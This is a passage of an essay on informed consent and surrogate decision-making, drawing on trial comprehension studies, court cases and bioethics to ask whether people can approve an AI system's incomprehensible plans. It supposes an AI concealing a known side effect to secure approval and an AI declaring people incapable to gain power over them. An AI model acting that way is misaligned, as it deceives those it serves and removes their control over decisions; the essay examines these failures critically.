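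Informed consent became a requirement in stages. In 1947, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors for experimenting on prisoners set out the ten principles of the Nuremberg Code. The first requires that people have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of an experiment before agreeing to it. Courts later set standards for ordinary treatment. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. An American appeals court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would consider significant, whatever other doctors usually disclose. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015), about a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not mentioned a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The court added that doctors must also disclose risks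 they should know would matter to the particular patient. These rulings are mainly about what doctors must tell patients, while the Nuremberg Code also requires that people understand what they are told, which is much harder to achieve.

### What do people in clinical trials understand?

Most studies of patients' understanding are about clinical trials. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 of them to estimate how many participants understood each part of what they had agreed to:

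| Part of the consent | Participants who understood it |
|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% |
| The study compares treatments | 62.9% |
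| Placebo (some people may get a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Only about half of participants understood randomisation, so at most about half understood everything on the list, and probably well under half did. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Tam and colleagues also found that understanding had not improved over thirty years.

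A 2024 update in *PLOS ONE* covers 117 studies of this question, but the averages obscure large differences in the results. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested people with questionnaires. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% among arthritis and other rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7% understood the side effects.

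Some of this variation is due to the tests. Some researchers questioned people within an hour of the consent discussion, and others waited up to five years, so most of the questionnaires measured memory as well as understanding. In an Italian study, patients could look up the answers in the consent form. About 97% of those who found the passage on benefits understood the benefits, compared with about 35% of those who did not find it. Someone ruling on a plan could presumably look things up too, so the closed-book scores may underestimate how well that person would understand it.

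People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on the test. If an AI system asked people whether they understood its plan, many who said yes would be wrong.

The picture for surgery is no better. In *Informed consent* (2009), a review of articles published up to 2006, only 6 of the 21 surgery studies with relevant data found adequate overall understanding. (Later papers sometimes misquote this review's figures as percentages of patients.)

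A patient who can't explain randomisation might still refuse a trial that was likely to harm them, so these scores don't directly show that patients consent automatically. But someone who can't name a single risk has little basis for telling a dangerous trial from a safe one.

### The therapeutic misconception

Some patients misunderstand what a trial is for. A doctor treating a patient tries to choose whatever is best for that patient, but a researcher running a trial wants to find out what works, which can mean choosing a treatment at random or ordering extra biopsies that don't help the patient. Bioethicists call confusing the two the *therapeutic misconception*. Steven Joffe, a cancer doctor quoted in CancerNetwork's *simplified forms can reduce anxiety and increase patient satisfaction*, describes it as the mistaken belief that every aspect of a study was designed to benefit the participants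 directly.

The best-known evidence comes from Joffe, Cook and colleagues, in *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials* (2001). They sent a questionnaire to 287 cancer patients in Boston within two weeks after each signed a trial consent form, and 207 replied. Of these, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the trial's treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

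Many of the people treating these patients misunderstood trials too. According to CancerNetwork's *language problems may contribute misconceptions about trials*, 54% of care providers did not agree that trials mainly exist to benefit future patients, compared with 25% of patients. AHRQ, an American government agency for health research, points out that many doctors encourage patients to join trials because they believe a trial is the patient's best option. A doctor who believes this will probably pass the misconception on, even when answering questions honestly. An honest AI system that overestimated how good its own plans were could mislead people in the same way.

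Giving a patient complete and accurate information may not correct this kind of mistake. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), the philosophers Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer. His doctor gives him a form, talks him through the risks of an experimental vaccine and answers his questions. When she asks a week later whether he is worried about the risks, he replies, "Risks?" He is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. His trust in her has led him to discount what she told him.

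### What improves understanding?

Better forms and longer conversations help people understand what they consent to, but not reliably. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent to research. In the pooled results, improved forms and longer discussions raised understanding significantly, while videos and other multimedia did not. But only 41% of the improved forms produced a significant gain individually. In one of the more successful trials, a phone call from a cancer nurse raised average scores from 66% to 83%.

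*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (2020) found that the best methods for helping patients understand the medical treatment they consent to require them to participate. Understanding improved significantly with 11 of 13 interactive digital tools and all three kinds of discussion that tested patients or had them explain the information back, but with only 6 of 14 written materials. Nearly half of the studies had a high risk of bias, so these success rates may be too high.

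Of the 52 studies in that review, 44 tested whether patients understood the risks, but only 16 tested whether they understood the alternatives. This seriously limits how well the results apply to value questions, because a council that knows everything about a proposed dam can still rule badly if nobody tells it that a wind farm would cost less.

The most useful recent experiment is by Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They wrote two shorter versions of a 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke drug, using tables, timelines and simpler words. They randomly assigned 334 healthy Americans to read one of the three forms and answer 14 questions without looking back at it.

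| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Said they would probably join the trial | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

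Readers of the medium form scored significantly higher than readers of either of the other two. The short form was as easy to read as the medium one, but its readers did not score significantly higher than readers of the dense 21-page form. Readability therefore isn't enough if a summary leaves out too much. Readers of the short form were also the most likely to want more information about the trial's procedures.

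Nearly everyone felt well informed, including the readers of the long form, who got about five of the 14 questions wrong on average. Readers of the two clearer forms were less willing to join, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the volunteers were not ill and had nothing at stake. If the difference were real, it would suggest that some people agree to trials only because they haven't understood them.

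### Consent forms written by AI

Language models can make consent forms easier to read. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, report that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms used at 15 American medical centres from grade 13.9 (university level) to grade 8.9. But in a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers thought a model's simpler text described the risks less well than the original. None of the studies of surgical forms that Koliou and colleagues discuss showed that patients understood more.

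Models can also make forms harder to read. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared texts written by doctors for 70 patients at a Beijing hospital with texts that the model DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote from the same records. Three specialists who did not know which texts were the model's gave them a median score of 60 and the doctors' texts 50. For describing alternative treatments, the model's median score was 5 and the doctors' was 1. But the model's texts required a higher reading level.

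In 19 of its 70 texts (27.1%), the model also stated as fact something about the patient that the records did not support, which the doctors never did. Most of these unsupported claims were medically plausible. A patient might notice a false claim about their own history but would be much less likely to notice one about what their test results implied. Reviewers found omissions in 14 of the doctors' texts and 6 of the model's, though this difference could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues did not show the model's texts to patients, so nobody knows which set patients would have understood better.

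People may accept an AI's explanations. In a British experiment that Koliou and colleagues describe, 87.6% of participants judged consent to be valid when an AI had supported the process. But only 59.5% were satisfied with the exchange, compared with more than 93% of those who thought the same words came from a doctor.

### Is consent invalid without understanding?

Most guidelines for medical research imply that consent without understanding is invalid. In *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich call this the *standard view*. On this view, researchers must disclose certain information because participants can't validly consent without understanding it. One set of international guidelines requires researchers to always disclose 26 items and to make sure participants have adequately understood them.

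If the standard view is right, a large share of trial participants never validly consented, and researchers have been violating their rights for decades. Few people who know the evidence react as if this were true. In a 2019 study, a panel of experts agreed on which facts people must understand before donating samples to a biobank (a store of tissue for research). They then learned that a third of potential donors still did not understand all of these facts after a second explanation and a retest. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude donors who did not understand them.

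In 2003, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan challenged the standard view that valid consent requires understanding, in *The Lancet*. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich 2014) sets out his argument. Requiring understanding would stop a lot of valuable research, so it needs a very good reason. The most plausible reason is that people need to understand a trial to protect their own interests. But in some trials, independent reviewers have confirmed that the likely benefit to participants outweighs the risks. Joining such a trial is in a patient's medical interest whether or not they understand it, so Sreenivasan concludes that their consent is valid. He thinks researchers have a duty to disclose information, and that people have mistaken the hope that patients will understand it for a second duty. He also points out that nobody questions a patient's right to *refuse* a trial,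 even when they refuse out of ignorance.

Bromwich replies that there are almost no trials like this. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds scans, blood tests or lumbar punctures, which carry risks and do nothing for the patient. A few studies add no such procedures, but patients who think those studies are designed for their benefit are right, so they don't have the therapeutic misconception. The argument also can't be extended to every low-risk trial, because it depends on the trial being good for the patient, not merely safe.

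This part of her reply may be slightly too strong, since closer monitoring during a trial could make up for a few extra blood tests. Her answer about refusals is more important. Someone who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but they keep all their rights and nobody has wronged them. Consenting lets another person do what would otherwise violate those rights, so it makes sense to require more understanding for consent than for refusal.

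### The drug with four risks

Bromwich agrees with Sreenivasan that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. She and Millum argue for this with two cases about a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D.

In the first case, the researcher, like everyone else, knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands and agrees to take the drug. In the second case, she also knows about C but doesn't mention it. She tells the volunteer the same things, and he again understands and agrees.

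His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although in both he understands the same facts and is equally unable to protect himself from risk C. The difference must therefore lie in what the researcher did.

A defender of the standard view could say that the volunteer has to understand every relevant fact the researcher knows. This requirement gives the right answers, but Millum and Bromwich object that it has lost its justification. If the volunteer needs to understand the risks to protect his interests, it shouldn't matter which risks the researcher knows about.

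Millum and Bromwich argue that disclosure protects people from a kind of illegitimate control. A researcher who hides a risk from a volunteer is partly making his decision for him. She has to disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him. If the fact would have changed his decision, hiding it invalidates his consent, even if she only wanted to spare him worry. She can also control his decision by explaining the risks in jargon, or in a language she knows he doesn't speak. Researchers risk doing the same when they keep using methods of explanation that they know don't work, although better ones are available, so the evidence on 21-page consent forms is relevant to this view too.

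### What does a person have to understand?

Millum and Bromwich don't think people can consent to something they know nothing about. A patient who mishears a request for blood and thinks the doctor is asking about traffic has not consented to anything by saying yes. On their account, people have to understand:

- that they are giving consent
- how to give or refuse it
- what they are consenting to

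The last of these is the hardest to pin down because the same act can be described in many ways, from "doing something to your body" to an account of every molecule. Consent changes what one person may do to another, so Millum and Bromwich say that both people must share an understanding of that change. Someone who agrees to a blood test has to know that the doctor will put a needle in their arm and remove some blood. They don't have to know the risk of infection or what the blood is for, provided the doctor has given them a fair chance to find out.

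Patients also don't need to know what an experience will be like to validly consent to it. Millum and Bromwich imagine Ezra, who has never had sex and agrees to have it with his partner. He can't know how it will feel, but he understands how and where she will touch him, and his consent is surely valid. This partly answers L. A. Paul's worry about transformative experiences, because Ezra can permit the experience even if he can't rationally judge whether it will be good for him.

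A patient can therefore give valid consent and still decide badly. Billy, another of Millum and Bromwich's examples, is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window during the explanation and barely looks at the form. He may know enough to give valid consent, since he understands that surgeons will open his skull and put something in his brain. Millum and Bromwich still think it may be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have some duty to help people decide well, especially when more is at stake. In practice, their view would require much more understanding for a brain implant than for a biobank.

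### A rescue without a shared language

Tom Dougherty, another philosopher, thinks this leaves out something that validity itself requires. The main example in his *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) is a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. She could wait for engineers who can free him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill him. Or she could prop up the roof with a beam that would crush his foot. They share no language. She conveys by gestures only that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

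The refugee seems to meet all of Millum and Bromwich's conditions, since the medic has hidden nothing and he knows that she is offering to move him. But Dougherty argues that his thumbs-up isn't valid consent, because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic has to do what is best for him, as she would if he were unconscious. A thumbs-down might still matter, since refusing requires less understanding than consenting.

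On this view, valid consent has two conditions: the person asking must take reasonable steps to inform the other person, and the other person must be in a good enough position to choose. Under the first condition, a researcher who gave patients radium enemas in 1900, when nobody knew the dangers, did not fail in her duty to inform them, but one who did the same in 2000 without a warning would have. The second condition can fail even when nobody is to blame, and it covers only the most important facts, such as major risks and whether there are alternatives.

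Dougherty does allow that people can accept some risks they don't understand. A patient who has tried and failed to grasp an operation's side effects can still know roughly how likely and how bad they are. That can be enough for the patient to take responsibility for going ahead.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill take a more demanding position in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). As Dougherty summarises it, consent requires successful communication, so a patient has to understand whatever the doctor has to disclose about an action's nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Millum and Bromwich also base their view on communication, but they think only the change in what the doctor may do has to be communicated. The refugee's case suggests that patients have to understand more than that, but it doesn't show that they have to understand everything on a consent form, since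 most of the form matters less than a 50% risk of paralysis.

Even the minimum may be hard to define. Dougherty imagines Taylor asking for permission to do something to Cameron as a surprise. Cameron says yes without knowing what Taylor will do, and this looks like consent. But if the surprise were a punch, Cameron could fairly object that they hadn't agreed to that. A plausible explanation is that Cameron consented only to the sorts of surprise they could imagine. If so, people who told an AI system to do whatever it thought best would not have approved a kind of action that had never occurred to them.

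### What carries over to AI plans?

The argument about hidden risks also applies to rulings on value questions. Suppose the system that proposes the long-life programme knows that the treatment makes people care less about their old friends. It leaves this out because it expects the fact to upset people and is confident they will be glad they went ahead. If knowing the fact would have changed their ruling, their approval is void, even though the system meant well and they understood everything it told them. Their approval would also be void if the system disclosed the fact only on page 40,000 of a forecast.

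A very capable system would also have to disclose more than a doctor does. Millum and Bromwich describe a patient who would have refused to join a trial if he had known that its lead investigator had a beard. His consent is valid, since his doctor had no reason to think he would care. A system that could predict people's reactions well would often know which facts would change their minds, so it could rarely claim not to have known.

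If nobody, including the system, knows that the treatment causes blindness after 150 years, people can still validly approve it, as long as they know it may have unknown effects. This assumes that the system's developers have looked for such effects. Millum and Bromwich think a researcher who hasn't kept up with the published research may get valid consent but still fails a professional duty.

The system in the programme knows about the new form of attachment but can't explain it, so this isn't a case of shared ignorance. People would be closer to the refugee's position than to that of the patients in 1900. Dougherty's allowance for risks of a known size might help if the system could estimate roughly how much better or worse the new attachments would make people's lives. But people would have to trust that estimate, and it depends partly on values they haven't formed yet.

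It is also unclear whether people would be consenting to "taking a pill every day", which everyone understands, or to "changing how you love people", which nobody does. Millum and Bromwich say that the right description is the one that captures which rights people are giving up. This seems to favour the second description, because secretly changing someone's attachments would wrong them in a way that secretly giving them a pill would not. Millum and Bromwich could reply that, like Ezra, people don't need to know how the change will feel. But Ezra knows what his partner will do to him, while people in the programme would have only a vague idea of what the treatment would do to them.

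Poor understanding is tolerable in medicine partly because a patient who signs without reading mostly risks their own body. Someone ruling on a public programme takes the same risk for other people, including children who have had no say, and whether they have the authority to do that is a separate question. A public that turns down the programme may also deny two centuries of life to people who want them, whereas a patient who turns down a treatment without understanding it loses only their own chance of benefiting.

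Ethics committees also help protect patients. A committee has normally reviewed a trial before anyone is asked to join it, and its members can usually understand the risks much better than most participants do. This review is a large part of why it seems acceptable to run trials in which half the participants don't understand randomisation. But if no human expert can understand a plan, a committee may understand little more of it than the public does. Other AI systems could review the plan, but people would then need some reason to trust them.

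Finally, medicine has base rates. Jerry Canterbury, the 19-year-old with the bad back, could have weighed a 1% risk of paralysis without knowing how a spinal cord works. Surgeons had some idea from earlier operations how often paralysis happened, and he knew well enough what it would mean to be unable to walk. The long-life programme has no earlier patients, and even a precise 30% chance of the new form of attachment would be little help to someone who didn't know whether to hope for it.

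## How are decisions made for people who cannot understand them?

Informed consent assumes that patients can weigh at least the main risks. A patient in a coma can't, so someone else has to decide for them. If no one can understand an AI system's plans, perhaps it should act for people as a good surrogate acts for such a patient.

American law and medical ethics usually give surrogates three standards to apply in order. They should first follow any wishes the patient clearly stated beforehand, for example in an advance directive, a document that says which treatments someone would accept. Without such wishes, they should use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If they can't work that out, they should act in the patient's *best interests*. Surrogates often have to guess, because most people never write an advance directive and an existing one may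 not cover the situation that arises (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*).

### Three patients who could not decide

In 1975, when Karen Ann Quinlan was 21, she stopped breathing for at least two 15-minute periods. She never regained awareness. Her father asked doctors to turn off her respirator, and they refused.

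In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court imagined her becoming "miraculously lucid" for a moment and seeing her condition. The judges had no doubt that she could then choose to stop treatment, so they looked for a way to exercise that choice for her. They gave little weight to remarks she had made to friends, and instead let her family give their best judgment of what she would want. Her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she had no reasonable chance of recovering awareness. The family thus answered the value question, while the experts checked the main fact it depended on. (Everyone expected her to die without the respirator, but she lived for nine more years.)

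Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to make such a decision. He was 67, with a mental age of about three, and had spent most of his life in institutions when he developed leukaemia in 1976. Chemotherapy offered a 30–50% chance of remission, probably for two to thirteen months, but it would make him very ill and staff might have to restrain him.

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, a Massachusetts court considered whether to withhold chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a man with leukemia who could not understand the treatment. Most patients with his illness choose chemotherapy, but the court thought their choice was weak evidence of what he would want, because most patients know why they are in pain and can hope the treatment will help. It thought a fair comparison would ask what people would choose if they knew only that "something outside of their previous experience"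 would happen to them, that it would hurt, and that its advantages involved ideas they could not grasp. The court approved withholding treatment, and he died of pneumonia in September 1976.

The judges said they were deciding as Saikewicz would have decided if he were competent, while taking into account that he was not and never would be. This is hard to make sense of, because a competent Saikewicz would have had beliefs and hopes that the real one never had, and nobody could know what they would have been. The judges relied mostly on the fear and pain he would feel, which looks more like a judgment about his best interests. Yet Massachusetts treats the two standards as different. According to *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a court there can't authorise such treatment merely because it would be good for the patient. It has to hold a full hearing, with a lawyer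 for the patient, and determine what the patient would choose.

At 25, Nancy Cruzan told a housemate that she would not want to go on living if she were sick or injured unless she could live "at least halfway normally". After a car crash in 1983 left her in a vegetative state, her parents asked to stop her tube feeding. Missouri's highest court refused because it found her remarks unreliable as evidence of what she would want.

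The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990) allowed Missouri to demand "clear and convincing" evidence of a patient's wishes, and said that states need not accept the family's view instead. One reason was that the two possible mistakes differ. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, someone may be able to correct the mistake later, but nobody can correct a wrongful decision to stop. (Later that year, more of Cruzan's friends testified about her wishes, and a Missouri judge let her parents stop the feeding.)

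### Interests, or will and preferences?

England and Wales combine these standards differently. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal of treatment is binding, but otherwise whoever decides for the patient must act in the patient's best interests. They must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether the patient is likely to regain the ability to decide. They must also help the patient take part as fully as possible. The patient's views are therefore part of the evidence about what is best for them, but don't automatically settle the decision.

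The Act also treats capacity as specific to each decision. Someone with dementia may be unable to manage a pension but able to choose where to live.

Many disability rights advocates think this still gives other people too much power. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and that states must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making with *supported decision-making*. For example, a man with a learning disability might choose his own home with help from supporters he trusts, who visit several homes with him, explain the rent in plain language and help him tell the landlord what he wants. If real efforts to learn what someone wants fail,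 the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences, not their best interests.

Canada and Australia joined the convention on the stated understanding that it permits substitute decisions in some cases. For a patient in a coma, the best interpretation of their will seems hard to distinguish from substituted judgment. The committee's view is much more convincing for people who can express preferences, because surrogates may be too quick to assume that someone can't decide when nobody has explained the choice properly.

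There is good reason to be wary of an AI system acting as everyone's surrogate, because most adults can understand most decisions with enough help, and a system that declared them incapable would be giving itself power over them. Juggins's Alice, whose AI reshapes problems until she can engage with them, gets something like supported decision-making. But support works by helping someone understand a choice, or at least form a preference about it, and it may not be able to do either for the changes to attachment in the long-life programme.

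### How often are surrogates right?

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and then asking the surrogates to predict the answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 of these studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses on a yes-or-no question.

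Later studies have found similar averages with a very wide spread. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of research on dementia and similar conditions, found that agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

These percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. In a study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted choices about stroke treatment with 76.5% accuracy overall. But in the first three of its four scenarios, someone who knew nothing about the patient except what most patients choose would have done slightly better:

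| Choice | Surrogates who were right | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

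In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but matching their predictions to patients at random would have been right 95.1% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In the fourth scenario, about a more complicated kind of trial, it was −0.02, which is no better than chance. Surrogates knew what people in general wanted but showed little sign of knowing how their own relative's wishes differed.

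The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes better when the two have discussed them beforehand. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the 2006 review found no significant benefit, and that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. A 1994 study of 50 pairs linked earlier discussion to much better predictions. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, in which case the talks may increase surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy.

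Surrogates may make some of these errors even when they understand the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that surrogates try to follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put aside their own wishes and attitude to risk. Other surrogates focus more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's wishes, as 78% did in one survey of mostly white, educated American women.

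Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life care preferences unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make end-of-life decisions for them, and nine revised at least one stated preference over five rounds. Their lifestyle preferences stayed stable, while their goals for care and views on pain and cost shifted. This pattern fits Fischhoff's account of basic values.

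### Could an AI model guess better?

If relatives predict a patient's wishes little better than someone who knows only the majority's answer, software might predict them better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Their *patient preference predictor* would use answers from a large survey about hypothetical treatments to predict what an incapacitated patient would want, based on characteristics such as age, education and religion.

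Critics objected that predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people wouldn't respect the patient even if the prediction were accurate. Suppose most religious women in their seventies would refuse a ventilator. That is evidence that one of them would refuse it too, but it is not her reason for refusing, and she might have resented anyone deciding her treatment that way.

Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor. Developers would further train a language model on material from one person, such as emails, health records and answers to questions about treatment. It would predict which treatments the person would want, how certain they would be, and how they would want others to make the decision. It could also show the evidence for its predictions. In one example, the evidence is an email a man wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he never wanted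 to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family could then judge how much that remark should count.

When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), nobody had finished and formally tested a full version of the personalised predictor. But researchers had tested simpler models on 1,811 Swiss survey participants. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that these models predicted whether people would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy. All three versions, including one that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' partners. Two of the people behind this test had earlier criticised the personalised proposal. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues,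 notes that language models such as GPT-4 can predict *average* choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it remains uncertain how well they can predict individual choices that differ.

A personalised model might fall back on the opinions most common in its original training data, though Earp and colleagues think better training can fix this. They concede that nobody can fully check a prediction about a real incapacitated patient. The patient can't answer, may die and, if they recover, may have changed too much to speak for their earlier self. The best available test is to ask people hypothetical questions while they can still answer, as the studies of human surrogates do.

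Relatives seem open to help from a preference predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but surrogates wanted to remain in charge of the decision. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Funer and Hempeler (2026) would rather see more investment in digital tools that help people record their wishes while they still can.

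All these predictors rely on answers people gave to similar questions that they understood. Someone asked about resuscitation has a fair idea of what death and disability are. Nobody has given an informed answer about the new attachments in the long-life programme, so even a model trained on everything humanity has written would have no examples to learn from. It could still produce a confident prediction, probably by treating the new attachments like old ones.

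### Who would check an AI surrogate?

Joseph Quinlan was much better informed than his daughter, but he was not a more intelligent kind of being. He could imagine being in her place, and the doctors, the ethics committee and the judges could all follow what he was deciding. If he had wanted her to die so that he could collect insurance money, someone might have noticed. The U.S. Supreme Court cited possible abuse by surrogates as one reason Missouri could require strong evidence.

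If an AI acted for people who can't follow its plans, only another AI could check its work as an equal. A court could check whether the AI had followed the required procedure or whether its developers stood to profit, but the court could not easily tell whether the AI's account of what people would want was faithful or self-serving. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition had the same problem.

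The standards become harder to apply as the gap in understanding grows. Substituted judgment requires that the person once held values that bear on the decision. The best-interests standard requires a theory of what is good for someone, though human surrogates rarely notice this because almost everyone agrees that pain and terror are bad. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores what happens when the gap is enormous.

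### Ants and their human servants

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines that ants have somehow got humans to work for them. The humans stand in for a superintelligent AI, and the ants for us. He assumes that the humans faithfully follow whatever arrangement the ants make, and asks whether any arrangement would count as a success, judged by the ants' own concepts.

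At first, the humans do only things that ants understand, such as building bridges for them and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can't help when an epidemic kills the colonies. Another group of humans has more freedom and gets satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms to keep doing this. This is another example of Goodhart's law, but the ants could not have foreseen the problem, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

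Tighter rules on what humans may do for ants prevent some disasters but cause others. If humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain a fungus. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use a fungicide. If the ants instead declare the anthill sacred and let humans do anything else, the humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it. The ants then stay on Earth forever, even if they might have liked to live in slightly different anthills on other planets.

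In the last arrangement, substituted judgment, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about this, because ants that could understand the question would have to be very different from actual ants. The same problem arose with Saikewicz, but his judges could at least consider pain and fear, which they could also feel. If the Council instead tried to maximise pleasure minus pain, Conitzer argues, it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for ants.

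Conitzer accepts that people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI if there is a correct view of what is good and the AI would be better at finding it than they are. But even if the AI were right about morality, its conclusions might not be in people's interests. He gives the example of a moral truth that required humanity to gradually die out and make way for a society of lizards.

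People may never be as far behind an AI as ants are behind people. Conitzer thinks language and culture make it somewhat plausible that humans could still weigh in usefully, given enough time and help. But he doubts that everything important is within human reach, since physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. That example is less discouraging for rulings than it sounds, because someone who understands what an MRI scan will do for them can decide whether to have one without any grasp of quantum mechanics.

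A more important difference is that people, unlike ants, can know there is something they don't understand. They can also leave instructions for that situation, such as "don't change how we think without asking" or "let these people decide". These would work like an advance directive, but an instruction that names a kind of change has to be clear enough for someone to tell when it applies.

### Deciding for people about the long-life programme

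A surrogate deciding about the long-life programme would first look for the person's known wishes. Many people have said they would like to live longer, and some have said they would never want to become a different person, but neither remark was about the new attachments. Missouri's judges found Cruzan's words too unreliable to act on even though she knew roughly what kind of life she was talking about, so these remarks would be much weaker evidence.

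Substituted judgment works for the familiar parts of a decision. A system could be fairly sure that a woman who has spent years caring for a husband with dementia would want protection from the disease. To judge what she would want about the new attachments, it would have to imagine her with concepts she lacks. In Quinlan's case, the judges imagined the patient with a few more facts but the same values. A woman who fully understood the new attachments might have different values as a result, and her wishes would then be a poor guide to what the actual woman wants.

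The comparison from Saikewicz's case avoids this, because it depends on what people would choose while they still don't understand. Many would presumably refuse if they knew only that something would permanently change how they love. But the argument for withholding Saikewicz's chemotherapy rested heavily on the suffering and fear he would feel without knowing why. The long-life treatment works gradually and might never frighten anyone, so the comparison is a weaker reason to refuse it.

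Under the best-interests standard, whether the programme is good for people depends on the theory of well-being. If well-being depends on how people feel, the programme is good for them as long as the altered people are happier. If it depends on people getting what they want, someone has to choose between their present and later wants. If a deep attachment to particular people is good in itself, the programme might harm even people who are delighted with it. A system that picked one of these theories would settle the value question that people were supposed to rule on.

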